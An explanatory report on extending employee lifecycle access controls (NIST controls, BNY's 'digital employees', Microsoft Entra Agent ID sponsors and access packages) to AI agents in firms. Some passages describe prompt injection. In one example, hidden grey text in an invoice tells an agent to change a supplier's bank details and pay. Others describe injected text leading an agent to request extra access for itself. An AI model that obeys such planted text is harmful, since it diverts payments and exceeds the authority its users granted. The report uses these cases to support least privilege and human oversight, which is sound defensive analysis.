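# Applying employee lifecycle controls to AI agents in firms, from onboarding to decommissioning

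## What employee lifecycle controls do, and what an AI agent is inside a firm

Employee lifecycle controls are the procedures a firm uses to decide who may use its computer systems, and for what, from a person's first day of work to the last. When the firm hires someone, it opens an account for them with a starting set of permissions. It changes those permissions when the employee changes roles and withdraws them when the employee leaves. Security staff call this the joiner-mover-leaver process. *Provisioning, Deprovisioning, JML, and Access Reviews*, a study guide from Open Exam Prep, ranks it among the most important patterns in access management.

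Firms now open accounts for AI agents as well. An AI agent is a language model that has instructions, tools, credentials and often stored memory, and that acts in software systems to achieve a goal. One agent might read suppliers' invoices, match them to purchase orders and schedule the payments. Because agents work in the same systems as staff and need permission to do so, a firm has reason to reuse the procedures it already runs for people. Whether a procedure will work for agents depends on what it does and which facts about people it relies on.

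*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a public catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the procedures in detail. Practitioners call it SP 800-53. US federal agencies outside national security must comply with it by law, according to MSSP Alert's *NIST Widens Security, Privacy Framework Beyond Federal Government*, and NIST intended the latest revision for private firms too. Each entry, or control, has a code, such as PS for personnel security, AC for access control, or IA for identification and authentication. Many controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as a number of hours or a list of people to notify.

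### One employee, from hiring to the last day

Suppose a manufacturer hires Dana as a clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. Under PS-3, the personnel screening control, the firm must screen her before it authorizes her access to any system, and rescreen her under conditions it has set. NIST gives background investigations as an example of screening. The depth of the screening depends on her position, because a related control, PS-2, requires the firm to assign a risk level to every position.

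Screening covers Dana's past. A separate control, IA-12, covers whether she is who she claims to be. It requires the firm to collect evidence of her identity, verify it, and "resolve user identities to a unique individual". Under PS-6 she then signs the access agreements, which include confidentiality terms and rules of acceptable use. By signing, she acknowledges that she has read and understood them and agrees to abide by them.

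She then gets an account, which is governed by AC-2, the account management control. The organization must decide which types of account it allows, appoint account managers, require approval for each new account, and record what each account may do. It must also monitor how accounts are used, review them at an interval it chooses, and tie account management to its procedures for transfers and departures. NIST's examples of account types include service accounts, which programs use, so AC-2 already covers software. But NIST wrote the personnel controls PS-3, PS-4 and PS-5 for "individuals" who have positions, employment and supervisors, so a firm that wants to apply them to an agent has to decide what those words would mean.

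Dana starts with the same set of permissions as everyone in her role, which practitioners call birthright access. It covers email, the supplier records and the screen for entering invoices, but does not let her approve payments. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which an account gets only the access its task needs. *Introduction to identity and access management*, a 2018 primer from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pairs this rule with the principle that a person's level of trust and access should match their personal and professional background.

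Many employers also put a new hire on probation, a trial period in which the employee has restricted authority and gains more only by meeting a stated standard. Dana's manager might not let her approve small payments until she has worked three months without a serious error. Probation is not one of the nine personnel controls in SP 800-53, so a firm that wants it for agents has to write the rules itself.

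Once Dana has settled into her job, she faces two kinds of recurring review, which firms easily confuse when they apply them to software. In an access review, a responsible person goes through her permissions and confirms or removes each one. Missouri Office of Administration's *Maintaining User Accounts* describes access reviews in which in-house staff, internal auditors or outside auditors check one application at a time or a whole system. A performance review judges the quality of her work. An employee can pass either review and fail the other, as when an excellent clerk holds far too many permissions.

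After two years Dana moves to procurement, where she can add new suppliers to the system. PS-5, personnel transfer, requires the firm to confirm that she still needs each of her permissions, change those that no longer fit, and notify the people it has designated, all within periods it has set. Open Exam Prep's *Provisioning, Deprovisioning, and Access Reviews* calls movers the trickiest of the three events. The new access arrives promptly because the employee cannot work without it, while the old access stays because nobody notices that it hasn't been removed. If Dana kept her old access, she could both create a supplier and enter its invoices, which would let her invent a company and bill her employer for goods or services it never received.

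When an employee leaves, NIST's personnel termination control, PS-4, requires the firm to disable her access within a set time, revoke her credentials, hold an exit interview on security topics, retrieve its property, and keep its own access to the information and systems she controlled. NIST adds that a firm may sometimes want to disable an account before telling the employee she is being dismissed.

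The set time varies. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *PS-4 Personnel Termination* allows 72 hours from the employee's last day. A version of AC-2 for law-enforcement systems, reproduced by myctrl.tools, allows one day to tell account managers that a user has left or transferred. Either deadline is of little use if nobody reports the departure. Tarleton State University's *PS-4* makes managers, account sponsors and the human resources (HR) department responsible for notifying the technology office, which disables the account as soon as it is notified. Software could send the notice or disable the account, but FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, the version of these controls for cloud providers that serve the US government, includes that automated step only in the strictest of its three baselines.

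Even when a departure is reported promptly, the leaver may keep access through a second system. NHS Suffolk and North East Essex ICB's *Joiners, leavers & role changes* warns local health staff about a patient-record system that lets people sign in without their smartcards and stores the rights they had at their last login. If an administrator removes a leaver's access in the central identity service but forgets the profile in the record system, that person can still sign in for up to a month. A firm that closes an employee's main account can easily assume it has removed all of that person's access. It could make the same mistake with an AI agent, because agents often have credentials in several systems.

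### What an agent consists of

Suppose next that the manufacturer sets up an agent to do Dana's first job. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a legal guide to that country's official guidance, lists an agent's components as a model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, and tools. The model does the planning, so this report does not treat it as a separate component. The list omits credentials, which matter most for access control. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, includes credentials among an agent's components and notes that a firm can revoke, rotate or share them.

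The model is the trained system that chooses the agent's actions, and in most firms it comes from an outside developer. Several agents can run on one model, and the firm or the developer can replace the model while the agent keeps its name and account. The instructions are standing text that defines the model's job, such as matching every invoice to a purchase order and referring anything above €10,000 to a person. Memory is information that the surrounding software stores from earlier runs and supplies to the model in later ones. Without it, the model processes each invoice with no record of earlier ones. Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as searching the mailbox, looking up an order or scheduling a payment.

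The model uses the payment system only through a host program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The host program shows the model the available tools, and the model produces a structured request, in this case to look up a purchase order by its number. The host program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model takes into account in its next request. The cycle repeats until the invoice is paid or a person has to step in. The user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Dana, by contrast, both chose the action and held the password when she paid an invoice.

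The credentials come in several forms. A service account belongs to a program and has its own name and permissions. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to another program through an application programming interface (API), the channel for such requests. Keys are convenient, but a key commonly works until somebody changes it, and it works for anyone who has a copy. If five agents share one key, the receiving service cannot tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

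OAuth is a standard that avoids handing over a password or a permanent key. In the description of Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST paper asking how existing identity standards might apply to agents, it specifies how systems generate, protect and deliver tokens. For the invoice agent it could work as follows:

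1. The agent's software asks the mail service for permission to read the invoices mailbox.
2. The finance manager signs in to the mail service and approves that request, and only that one.
3. The mail service issues an access token, a digital credential that the agent's software presents with each request and that stops working after a limited time, often an hour or so.
4. It may also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and which the software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

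Refresh tokens exist because work can outlast an access token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, notes that long-running agent tasks raise this problem and calls for refresh methods that do not undermine least privilege. A thief can use a stolen access token only until it expires, but can use a stolen refresh token to keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes it, or disables it early. Revoking an agent's access therefore means finding every key and refresh token it holds, since closing its named account may not be enough.

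Firms also choose whose name appears in the records. If the agent signs in as the finance manager, which is called impersonation, the payment log shows only the manager. South finds that agents often work this way, making it hard to tell afterwards who did what. Under delegation, the agent acts for the manager under its own identity, and the log shows both. NCSC wants firms to be able to tie every action in a system to the user who performed it, and impersonation prevents this even though the agent breaks no technical rule.

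None of these credentials can establish whether a particular payment is right. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows it. An agent can present a valid token and still lack authority for what it is about to do. The way users instruct agents makes it harder to determine what they have authorized. South points out that clicks and completed forms in ordinary software record fairly clearly what the user approved, whereas a user may give an agent a scanned invoice and a spoken command. The agent then has to work out how much authority the user meant to give.

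An agent with valid credentials can still take improper actions because of prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. For example, an invoice might include a line in pale grey type saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the account number and pay today. The model receives both its employer's instructions and the invoice as text, and may treat the grey line as an order. The agent's software then changes the bank details using a genuine token and the agent's usual account, so the log looks normal. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, in which the agent follows an untrusted document's instructions with the authority of the person who set the task.

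Forged invoices fool human clerks too, but wording that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the rest, because every copy runs on the same model with the same instructions. Least privilege limits the loss, since an agent without permission to edit bank details cannot edit them whatever the invoice contains. Setting least privilege for an agent is difficult, however, when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and Booth and colleagues put how to do so to the industry as an open question.

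### What the controls assume about people

Employee controls depend on facts about people so ordinary that there was little reason to write them down. At least five of these facts matter for AI agents.

IA-12 and any record that attributes an action to a user depend on each person having one identity. An agent has no body, so it is less clear what counts as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated, and note that a single configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. An agent may also start other agents and hand them part of its task, in which case each handover should narrow the permissions. Copies can also weaken what NIST calls dual authorization, in which two authorized individuals must approve a sensitive action, because the value of the second approval lies in its coming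 from somebody else. If one copy of a model prepares a payment and another approves it, both approvals may reflect the same judgement.

The firm also expects HR to know about every change. Hiring, transfers and resignations all produce paperwork, partly because they affect pay, and that paperwork can trigger the change in access. But an employee in marketing may be able to create an agent in an afternoon with no HR record. Someone may later give the agent a new tool, rewrite its instructions or switch its model, and any of these can change its job as much as a transfer would change Dana's. The agent also won't resign, so it may keep running after its project ends or after its sponsor (the named person who answers for its purpose, access and continued existence) leaves the company. Open Exam Prep suggests starting from a different register for software, such as an inventory of cloud systems.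 That can work if the firm requires agents to be registered before they get credentials.

Nearly all the other controls are timed for people working at human speed. A quarterly access review, or a 72-hour limit for closing an account, is tolerable because one person can do only so much in that time. An agent that scheduled one payment a minute would schedule 4,320 in 72 hours. The alarms are also based on human habits. Under AC-2, NIST's examples of atypical use are access at odd hours and from unusual places. An agent may properly work at three in the morning from a data center, so a firm would have to watch for other signs, such as the number of payments per hour or a first attempt to change a bank account. An optional addition to AC-2 covers revoking privileges immediately, without waiting for the user to start a new session, but FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* does not assign it to any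 baseline.

Screening and probation both infer future conduct from past conduct, which is reasonable for people because their character usually changes little from month to month. The inference is less reliable for an agent. Otsuka and colleagues stress that one model can give different outputs to identical inputs, and that a change of configuration between enrollment and action changes behavior. If the model is replaced but the agent keeps its name, its good record may describe a system that no longer exists. A prompt injection can also change an agent's behavior within a single run. However, a model stays the same until its developer retrains it or the firm replaces it, and a firm can test an unchanged agent on the same thousand invoices as often as it likes, which no employer could do with an applicant. An agent's past record is therefore useful evidence, but only about the combination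 of model, instructions and tools that produced it.

Finally, employees who break the rules can lose pay and reputation or face legal action. PS-8 requires a formal process for sanctioning people who break security rules, and at the exit interview the firm reminds the leaver of confidentiality agreements that still apply. An agent has no salary or legal personality, and it would process a written warning only as more text. Its developer may have trained it to refuse fraud, but the firm has to test for that and cannot produce it by threatening dismissal. Deterrence therefore has to target people, including the developer, the employee who configured the agent and, above all, the sponsor. It is not yet clear how far the law will help, since Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The firm can still sanction the sponsor if its records show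 who that is.

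## Onboarding at BNY: agents with employee numbers and supervisors

The Bank of New York Mellon, now known as BNY, lists AI agents in its corporate directory and calls them digital employees. Microsoft, which sells the bank cloud computing and AI software, put their number at nearly 140 in May 2026. Each has a login, an avatar, an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output, so the bank knows whom to ask when one goes wrong. Mistakes could be expensive, because BNY moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day and is one of 29 institutions worldwide large enough for their failure to unsettle markets on several continents.

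A digital employee can consist of several agents. Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, described it in October 2025 as a bundle of agents to which the bank gives a login and an email address so it can work in the bank's systems much as a person would, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*.

*Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025) reported in June 2025 that BNY had dozens of digital employees but only two jobs for them, repairing vulnerable code and validating payment instructions. Each job could have a few dozen running copies, so the bank was evidently counting copies rather than jobs. The total reached 134 in February 2026, according to *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026), and about 140 that spring. The published totals do not show how much of that growth came from new jobs and how much from more copies of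 old ones.

### From an idea to a login

The staff who do the work often come up with the idea for a digital employee. Rachel Lewis, a BNY operations executive, says in Business Chief's *BNY CEO* that whoever has the idea gets to build the agent. To go live, an agent has to pass sixteen steps, including review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations. In a model risk evaluation, specialists who usually did not build the model test whether it works for its intended use and where it fails. Banks were already running these evaluations on software such as credit-scoring models.

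This review replaces personnel screening, and it suits agents better than a background check would because the bank can test the agent itself before giving it a login. But Microsoft's description leaves out much of what another firm would need to copy the process, including a list of the sixteen steps, the share of proposals that fail, and which changes send an approved agent back for review. Repeat reviews matter a good deal at BNY because an agent could get a different model and keep its employee number. According to BNY's *AI In the Next Phase*, the bank's AI platform, Eliza, offers builders models from several developers, and the bank keeps adding new ones.

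Digital employees are also a small minority of the agents at the bank. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that more than one in three employees has built a custom agent on Eliza. With some 48,000 staff, that is at least 16,000 people. The account is favorable, and Forrester had worked with BNY for months. Microsoft mentions employee numbers and supervisors only for the 140 or so digital employees. BNY is exploring a tool that would record an employee's workflow and draft the instructions for a new digital worker in about an hour, which used to take weeks. If drafting becomes that quick, the sixteen steps will be the slow part, and managers will probably press for fewer of them.

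An approved agent signs in under its own account, not its supervisor's. Leigh-Ann Russell, BNY's chief information officer, told Bousquette that each instance works narrowly within one team, so no digital employee has broad access to information across the company. This applies least privilege to each copy separately. Two payment validators may run on the same model with the same instructions but have access to different records because they work for different teams. An attacker who takes over one of them with a malicious line in a payment message can reach only that team's data, though the same line would probably work on the other copies too.

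A team can still use many systems. Microsoft describes another digital employee that answers clients' questions about payments. If a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at two in the morning, New York time, to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the agent reads the message, judges how urgent it is, pulls records from multiple systems and drafts a reply. A human manager reviews the draft before it goes out. This agent needs more protection than one that only repairs addresses, because it has access to several sets of records and regularly reads text from outside the bank, which could contain a prompt injection. The manager's review of each draft would stop the agent from sending one client's records to another.

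### The payments agent, step by step

BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual repairs a day to payments with missing country codes, malformed addresses or garbled routing fields. The bank had tried software bots that followed a fixed script through each screen. The scripts worked poorly with its mix of old and new systems, and Lewis says maintaining them took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs.

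In spring 2025 her team and BNY's engineers built a digital employee for one part of this work. Suppose that a cross-border payment names a supplier in York and gives no country:

1. The agent reads the supplier's address on the payment.
2. It calls a mapping service to find out whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It validates the country code, which for the British city should be GB.
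4. It submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

The model's judgement matters most in the first two steps, where it interprets a messy address and decides which of the mapping service's answers fits. Ordinary software can validate a country code from a fixed list. In Microsoft's description, the agent does not choose the supplier or the amount, and a person sees the correction before the payment moves on. BNY kept the scope tight because a narrow task is easier to audit and a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer. Later digital employees may have a broader scope. According to Briefly's *BNY's CEO on the firm's newest crop of managers*, an extract from a Business Insider interview, each one has roughly two dozen skills.

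In a case study that also promotes Microsoft's products, BNY and its supplier Microsoft report that payment validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open investigations in payments have fallen by nearly 80%. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) repeated the 80% figure in October but does not independently confirm it. The gain in speed is easy to believe, since software can look up an address quickly. The fall in investigations is harder to assess because Microsoft gives no starting number or period. BNY was also reorganizing its whole operation in those years, which may account for part of the fall.

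Neither figure is an error rate, and a bank can validate payments faster while sending more of them to the wrong country. Neither Microsoft nor Forrester reports any failures by the digital employees or cites an outside audit. The financial return is just as hard to check. The Wells Fargo analyst Mike Mayo asked on the July 2026 earnings call what AI had been worth to the bank (Benzinga, *Bank of New York Mellon Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Vince answered that it was getting a return but did not break out the numbers.

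The agent's speed also puts pressure on human reviewers. A clerk who needs five or six minutes for each repair finishes ten to twelve an hour, while the agent can produce 120. If the bank has 3,000 repairs a day, reviewing each for one minute would take 50 hours of staff time. A manager will be tempted to allow less, and a reviewer who has just approved two hundred correct repairs may stop looking closely at the next one. The log would still show that a person approved every payment. BNY could easily test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding a few deliberately wrong corrections to the queue each week and counting how many they catch.

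### Scorecards and a planned agency

BNY's supervisors watch a live dashboard that shows how much work each digital employee has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed and whether reviewers approved the results. The dashboard will quickly show that an agent has slowed down or stopped. It is less reliable for judging whether the work is correct, because reviewers can approve wrong results. Vince says managers also give digital employees performance reviews.

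The payments team's reviewers were sending back some of the agent's responses. The team concluded that the responses weren't wrong and that the reviewers were rejecting them because they were used to the way people had done the work. Microsoft writes that the team handled this as it would with a new hire, through coaching, recalibration and retraining. The team may well have been right, but a team that has built an agent has an interest in blaming the reviewers, and the approval rate alone can't show who was at fault. To find out, somebody has to grade a sample of the work against a fixed standard, as the research group Epoch AI does when it tests models on its own staff's tasks.

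"Coaching" an agent means changing its instructions, memory, tools or model. Any such change can also alter how the agent handles payments that had drawn no complaints. A firm that sees the change as coaching may not think to retest the agent.

Michelle O'Reilly, BNY's head of talent, is leading work on a more formal process, the Digital Employee Agency. Its first purpose is to decide whether a piece of work calls for a digital employee, a human employee or a contractor. O'Reilly wants managers to be able to describe the work and get a recommendation from the system. The agency would also handle onboarding, scorecards and, "eventually, when a better version comes along," a structured offboarding. As of May 2026, BNY was still developing it.

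The offboarding plan covers the easiest case, in which a better version arrives and somebody already working on the agent has a reason to shut the old one down. An agent is more likely to be left running when its project has ended or its supervisor has left the bank. In an attack, the bank would have to cut the agent off within minutes and couldn't wait for a scorecard. Microsoft's account covers neither of these last two situations.

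### Controls and labels

Some of the features BNY gives its digital employees restrict them, while others, such as avatars, only make them look like staff. Separate accounts let the bank distinguish an agent's actions from its supervisor's in the logs and shut out the agent without locking out the supervisor. Limits on task and team greatly reduce the damage that one malicious instruction could do. Without human approval, a wrong country code would go out with the payment.

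A job title can give an agent too much access in a firm whose identity system grants permissions by role, which is how Dana got her starting access. If a firm lists an agent as a payments analyst, the system may give it everything a human analyst gets, even though an agent that only repairs addresses doesn't need most of it. An employee number is useful only if it links the agent's account to a supervisor and prompts somebody to act when that supervisor moves on.

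A supervisor can control an agent only to the extent that he or she has time to supervise it. Picker and Shah report that Lewis oversaw nine digital employees along with thousands of people in February 2026, so she can't have been checking individual addresses. At BNY, reviewers catch mistakes in single payments, while the supervisor is responsible for what the agent does overall. A firm that copies the scheme has to pay for both.

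The log is the remaining control. Michael Demissie, BNY's head of applied AI, told Forrester that every action a digital employee performs is fully auditable and that the bank logs the rationale. A log of actions is strong evidence because the bank's systems can record them without relying on the model. A rationale that the model writes is weaker because it can sound sensible without being the reason for the action.

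### The objection to calling agents employees

Two years before Microsoft's case study, Lattice, an American HR software company, tried to turn employee records for agents into a product. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, announced that Lattice would be the first to give "digital workers" official employee records. Customers would onboard the digital workers, set them goals, measure their performance, grant them access to systems and assign them a manager, which is close to what BNY does now.

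The reaction on LinkedIn was hostile. Sawyer Middeleer of Aomni, which itself sells AI agents, wrote that treating agents as employees disrespected the humanity of a firm's real employees and implied that the firm saw people as resources to measure against machines. Three days after the announcement, Lattice added a note to it saying that the idea had raised questions that had no clear answers yet and that the company would not pursue digital workers in its product.

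Lattice gave up too early for anyone to learn whether its records would have kept agents under control. Middeleer objected to comparing agents with people, and that objection would apply to BNY even if all its controls worked perfectly. The Digital Employee Agency makes that comparison each time it considers whether to give a job to a person or an agent. Picker and Shah report that people were doing some of the digital employees' jobs a year earlier, and that BNY's human workforce fell from about 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100. Dermot McDonogh, the chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that the decline had little to do with AI yet, and in July that the bank's class of early-career hires was three times as big as three years before. Even if he is right, staff have some reason to doubt him when they see agents added to the directory while colleagues are leaving.

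Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, told Bousquette that "digital employees" was mainly a helpful way for business people to think about AI tools. In his view, agents differ fundamentally from both human employees and traditional software, and may need their own kind of access management. The employee label can hide that need, because people may assume that existing HR procedures already cover it. It can also blur responsibility, because saying "the digital employee got it wrong" doesn't identify anyone who can answer for the mistake.

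The label helps by giving managers a routine they already know. A supervisor who thinks of an agent as a team member may check its work more often than one who thinks of it as installed software. But that benefit comes from making a named person responsible for checking the work, which a firm can do without putting the agent on the staff list. Microsoft's own identity product, Entra Agent ID, does this by giving an agent a sponsor.

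## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: recording who answers for an agent as people and roles change

Many firms keep their staff's accounts in Microsoft Entra, a directory that also controls which systems each person can sign in to. Entra Agent ID adds AI agents to that directory, so a firm can run a version of the joiner-mover-leaver process for them. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organizations had since May registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, the management product that relies on these identities.

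### Blueprint, agent identity and agent user account

Dana needed one account, but an agent in Entra can have several linked records. The blueprint is a template with permissions that agents can inherit. The agent identity is an individual agent's own account. An agent that needs a mailbox or a presence in Microsoft Teams can also have an agent user account, which belongs to that identity alone. The blueprint principal lets a supplier's blueprint create agent identities in a customer's directory.

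Suppose the manufacturer runs three invoice agents, one for each country it operates in, and creates all three from one blueprint. The sign-in logs show which agent signed in, and the firm can disable one while the others keep running. If all three misbehave, an administrator can disable the blueprint, which Microsoft says blocks the existing agents and prevents anyone from creating more from it.

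Microsoft says agents in the same project on Foundry, its developer platform, share an Entra identity until somebody publishes them. A firm testing five agents in the same project therefore can't tell from the identity alone which of them opened a file it shouldn't have.

A mistake in a blueprint also spreads to its agents. For each application, an administrator can list the permissions that agents inherit or let them inherit all the permissions the blueprint has. With the second setting, a permission added to the blueprint later for one agent automatically reaches the others. If the German invoice agent needs permission to edit supplier records, the French and Polish agents may get it too. Microsoft advises starting with a short list of permissions.

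### Owner, sponsor and manager

Dana's manager could set her work, request her access and vouch for her if security staff noticed something odd. For agents, Microsoft divides these duties among an owner, a sponsor and a manager.

The owner, usually a developer or IT specialist, handles the technical side, including settings and credentials. The sponsor, the only compulsory role, answers for the agent's purpose. The sponsor requests access for the agent, decides whether the firm still needs it, and may have to judge during a security incident whether its behavior is normal. The manager is the agent's superior on the organization chart and can request access for its user account but can't change or delete it.

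Sponsors have few technical powers. They can disable an agent, change its sponsors, and delete it, though an owner can undo the deletion. Under Microsoft's earlier documentation, they could also re-enable a disabled agent. In September 2026 the company reserved that step for owners and administrators, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to the documentation. The new rule makes sense because disabling an agent by mistake usually causes some delay, while re-enabling a compromised one can let an attacker back in, and sponsors cannot replace its credentials. But if a disabled agent has no owner, only an administrator can now re-enable it.

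If an employee creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Entra normally makes that employee the sponsor. The agent then has a sponsor on record, but that person may only have been trying out an idea. Creating agents is also getting easier. Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building them, now gives every new agent an identity automatically, and administrators can't opt out. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* notes that some Microsoft pages date this change to May 2026 and others to July. From November, ordinary users can also create blueprints unless an administrator turns the setting off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) also reports that the setting is on by default.

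BNY reviews an agent before giving it a login, but a draft agent in Copilot Studio has an identity before anyone reviews it. A firm that uses Entra as its register of agents therefore needs a separate record of which ones it has approved.

### One agent from creation to its sponsor's resignation

Suppose Ruth, who runs accounts payable at the manufacturer, builds an invoice agent in March. A colleague gives it a new task in June, and Ruth resigns in November. The table shows what Entra does at each point, assuming the agent gets part of its access for six months at a time.

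| Event | Who gets a notice | The agent's access | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: Ruth creates the agent and requests access | The people who approve that access | It inherits the blueprint's permissions at once and gets the rest on approval | It has only the inherited permissions |
| June: a colleague changes its task | Nobody, unless it needs new access | Unchanged | It does the new task with its old access |
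| September: the six months are nearly over | Ruth, as sponsor | Unchanged until the end date | The time-limited access ends |
| November: Ruth resigns, and the firm has set up all three sponsor tasks | Her manager and any co-sponsors | Unchanged | Her manager becomes sponsor and the agent keeps running |
| November: Ruth resigns, and the firm has set up none of them | Nobody | Unchanged | The agent keeps running, and Microsoft's pages conflict on who its sponsor is |

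The six-month access comes in an access package, a bundle of permissions that a firm can grant as a unit, with an end date. It can include group memberships, permissions to use particular applications, and administrative roles in Entra. Ruth can request the package for the agent, the agent's software can request it, or an administrator can assign it directly. Letting the agent make the request saves time, but a malicious instruction in an invoice could then lead it to ask for more access than its job requires. The approver would have to catch this, and should probably check with Ruth before approving anything the agent has requested for itself.

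In September, Ruth gets a notice that the package is about to expire. If she asks for an extension, the approvers may have to agree again. If she ignores the notice, the agent loses that access. Employees such as Dana usually keep their access unless someone removes it. The expiry date is one of the best features of the design because it doesn't depend on HR paperwork or on anyone noticing that something has changed.

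The expiry date, however, covers only the access in the package. The agent keeps whatever it inherited from the blueprint and any permission an administrator granted outside the package. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that such direct grants lack expiry, approval and audit controls. A firm will get the most from the expiry date by putting routine permissions in the blueprint and sensitive ones in a package. For the most powerful roles, it could also use just-in-time access, which lets an account hold a role only while it needs it for a task. In November, Microsoft (2026) extended this to agents in preview, an early release for customers to try.

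### A change of task without an HR event

When Ruth's colleague edits the agent's instructions in June, no HR record changes, so nothing starts the mover process. Suppose the agent used to match invoices to purchase orders and now also corrects suppliers' bank details. If it lacks permission to edit supplier records, somebody has to request that permission, and an approver can ask why. The old access package also stays in force, so the agent can accumulate permissions as its tasks change, as an employee does.

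If the agent could already edit those records, no request is necessary. Its identity, sponsor and permissions stay the same, even though its job has become much more dangerous. They also stay the same if the firm switches the agent to another model.

Entra's monitoring might detect some changes of this kind. Microsoft says it checks for signs such as a spike in sign-ins or access to unfamiliar resources. An agent that starts making bad edits to a supplier file it already opens every day would show neither sign. The firm can close most of this gap with its own rule that the sponsor must reconfirm an agent's access before anyone publishes a change to the agent's instructions, tools or model. The program that developers use to publish agents would have to enforce the rule, because the change happens there.

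### When the sponsor leaves

Ruth's resignation is an ordinary HR event, so Entra can handle it with the firm's existing lifecycle workflows, which are series of automatic steps that run when somebody joins, moves or leaves. Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* lists three tasks for departing sponsors. One emails Ruth's manager, another emails any co-sponsors, and the third makes the manager a sponsor of all Ruth's agents and removes Ruth as a sponsor. The same tasks are available when a sponsor changes jobs.

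Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens without a workflow when a sponsor leaves. In its governance overview, Microsoft writes that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* agrees but warns that the transfer happens without notice, so the agent keeps its permissions and the manager doesn't know that he or she now answers for it. But the task list presents the transfer as a workflow task that an administrator has to select and that requires the employee's manager field to be filled in.

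Simform, a consultancy that builds agents on Microsoft's cloud, accepts the narrower description. Its example is a finance manager who builds an agent in March and leaves in September. HR disables her account, but nobody has built the workflow, or her manager field is blank because the department head left in June. The agent keeps running with a former employee as its sponsor. Simform sells help with such problems, but its reading fits the detailed instructions better than the overview does. A firm can check how its own directory behaves in an afternoon by creating a dummy employee who sponsors a dummy agent, then putting the employee through its leaver process.

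If the finance director has replaced Ruth on the record, the next expiry notice will reach someone who can decide whether to renew the package. If Ruth is still listed, the notice may go to a closed mailbox, and the package will lapse. That is secure, but the firm may discover the problem only when suppliers complain about unpaid invoices. An agent that gets all its access through the blueprint or direct grants, however, could run for years under Ruth's name.

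Even a transfer that works as designed can assign an agent to the wrong person. The finance director may never have heard of the agent. Microsoft's sample email says that the new sponsor has taken over the departing employee's agents, but it doesn't list them or explain what they do. The firm can rewrite the email, but someone still has to supply the explanation. A director who takes over twenty agents this way will be reluctant to switch any of them off, because one might be doing essential work such as running the payroll.

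Transfers can also go wrong when the sponsor changes jobs inside the firm. The workflow looks up the sponsor's manager and hands the agents to that person. If a sponsor moves from finance to marketing and HR has already entered the new manager, an accounts payable agent could end up with the head of marketing. The firm would have to check the order in which its systems make these changes.

Earlier notice would help with departures. Administrators can start a workflow up to 180 days before or after an employee's leave date, according to the change summaries in Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*. If the manufacturer warns the finance director two weeks before Ruth leaves, Ruth can still explain what the agent does and which permissions it needs. She may also be able to suggest a better sponsor than the director.

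Microsoft also allows certain groups to act as sponsors, so that an agent still has a sponsor when one person leaves or changes roles. Every member of the group has a sponsor's powers, which helps when someone has to stop the agent outside working hours. Group sponsorship is less helpful for routine decisions, because each member can assume that a colleague has read the notice. Two named sponsors who both know the agent would probably work better.

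### Reconfirmation, minimum sponsors and inactivity

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) told customers that they could require sponsors or owners to verify their agents periodically, but had to manage this manually. It has since released a preview of lifecycle policies for agents. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, these policies let a firm require periodic confirmation that it still needs an agent, set a minimum number of sponsors, and monitor for inactivity. They also provide for notices, grace periods and enforcement actions.

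A sponsor's name in a directory proves only that somebody entered it, perhaps years ago. Reconfirmation helps because a recent reply shows that the sponsor still works at the firm and at least receives the messages. The policy's value depends on what happens when a sponsor doesn't reply. If the agent stops after a grace period, sponsors will learn to answer. If the firm only sends another reminder, Ruth's agent could keep running after she leaves.

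Requiring at least two sponsors for each agent would give the manufacturer someone to ask when Ruth leaves. Her agent would also be less likely to end up without a valid sponsor, though two people from the same small team may leave in the same reorganization.

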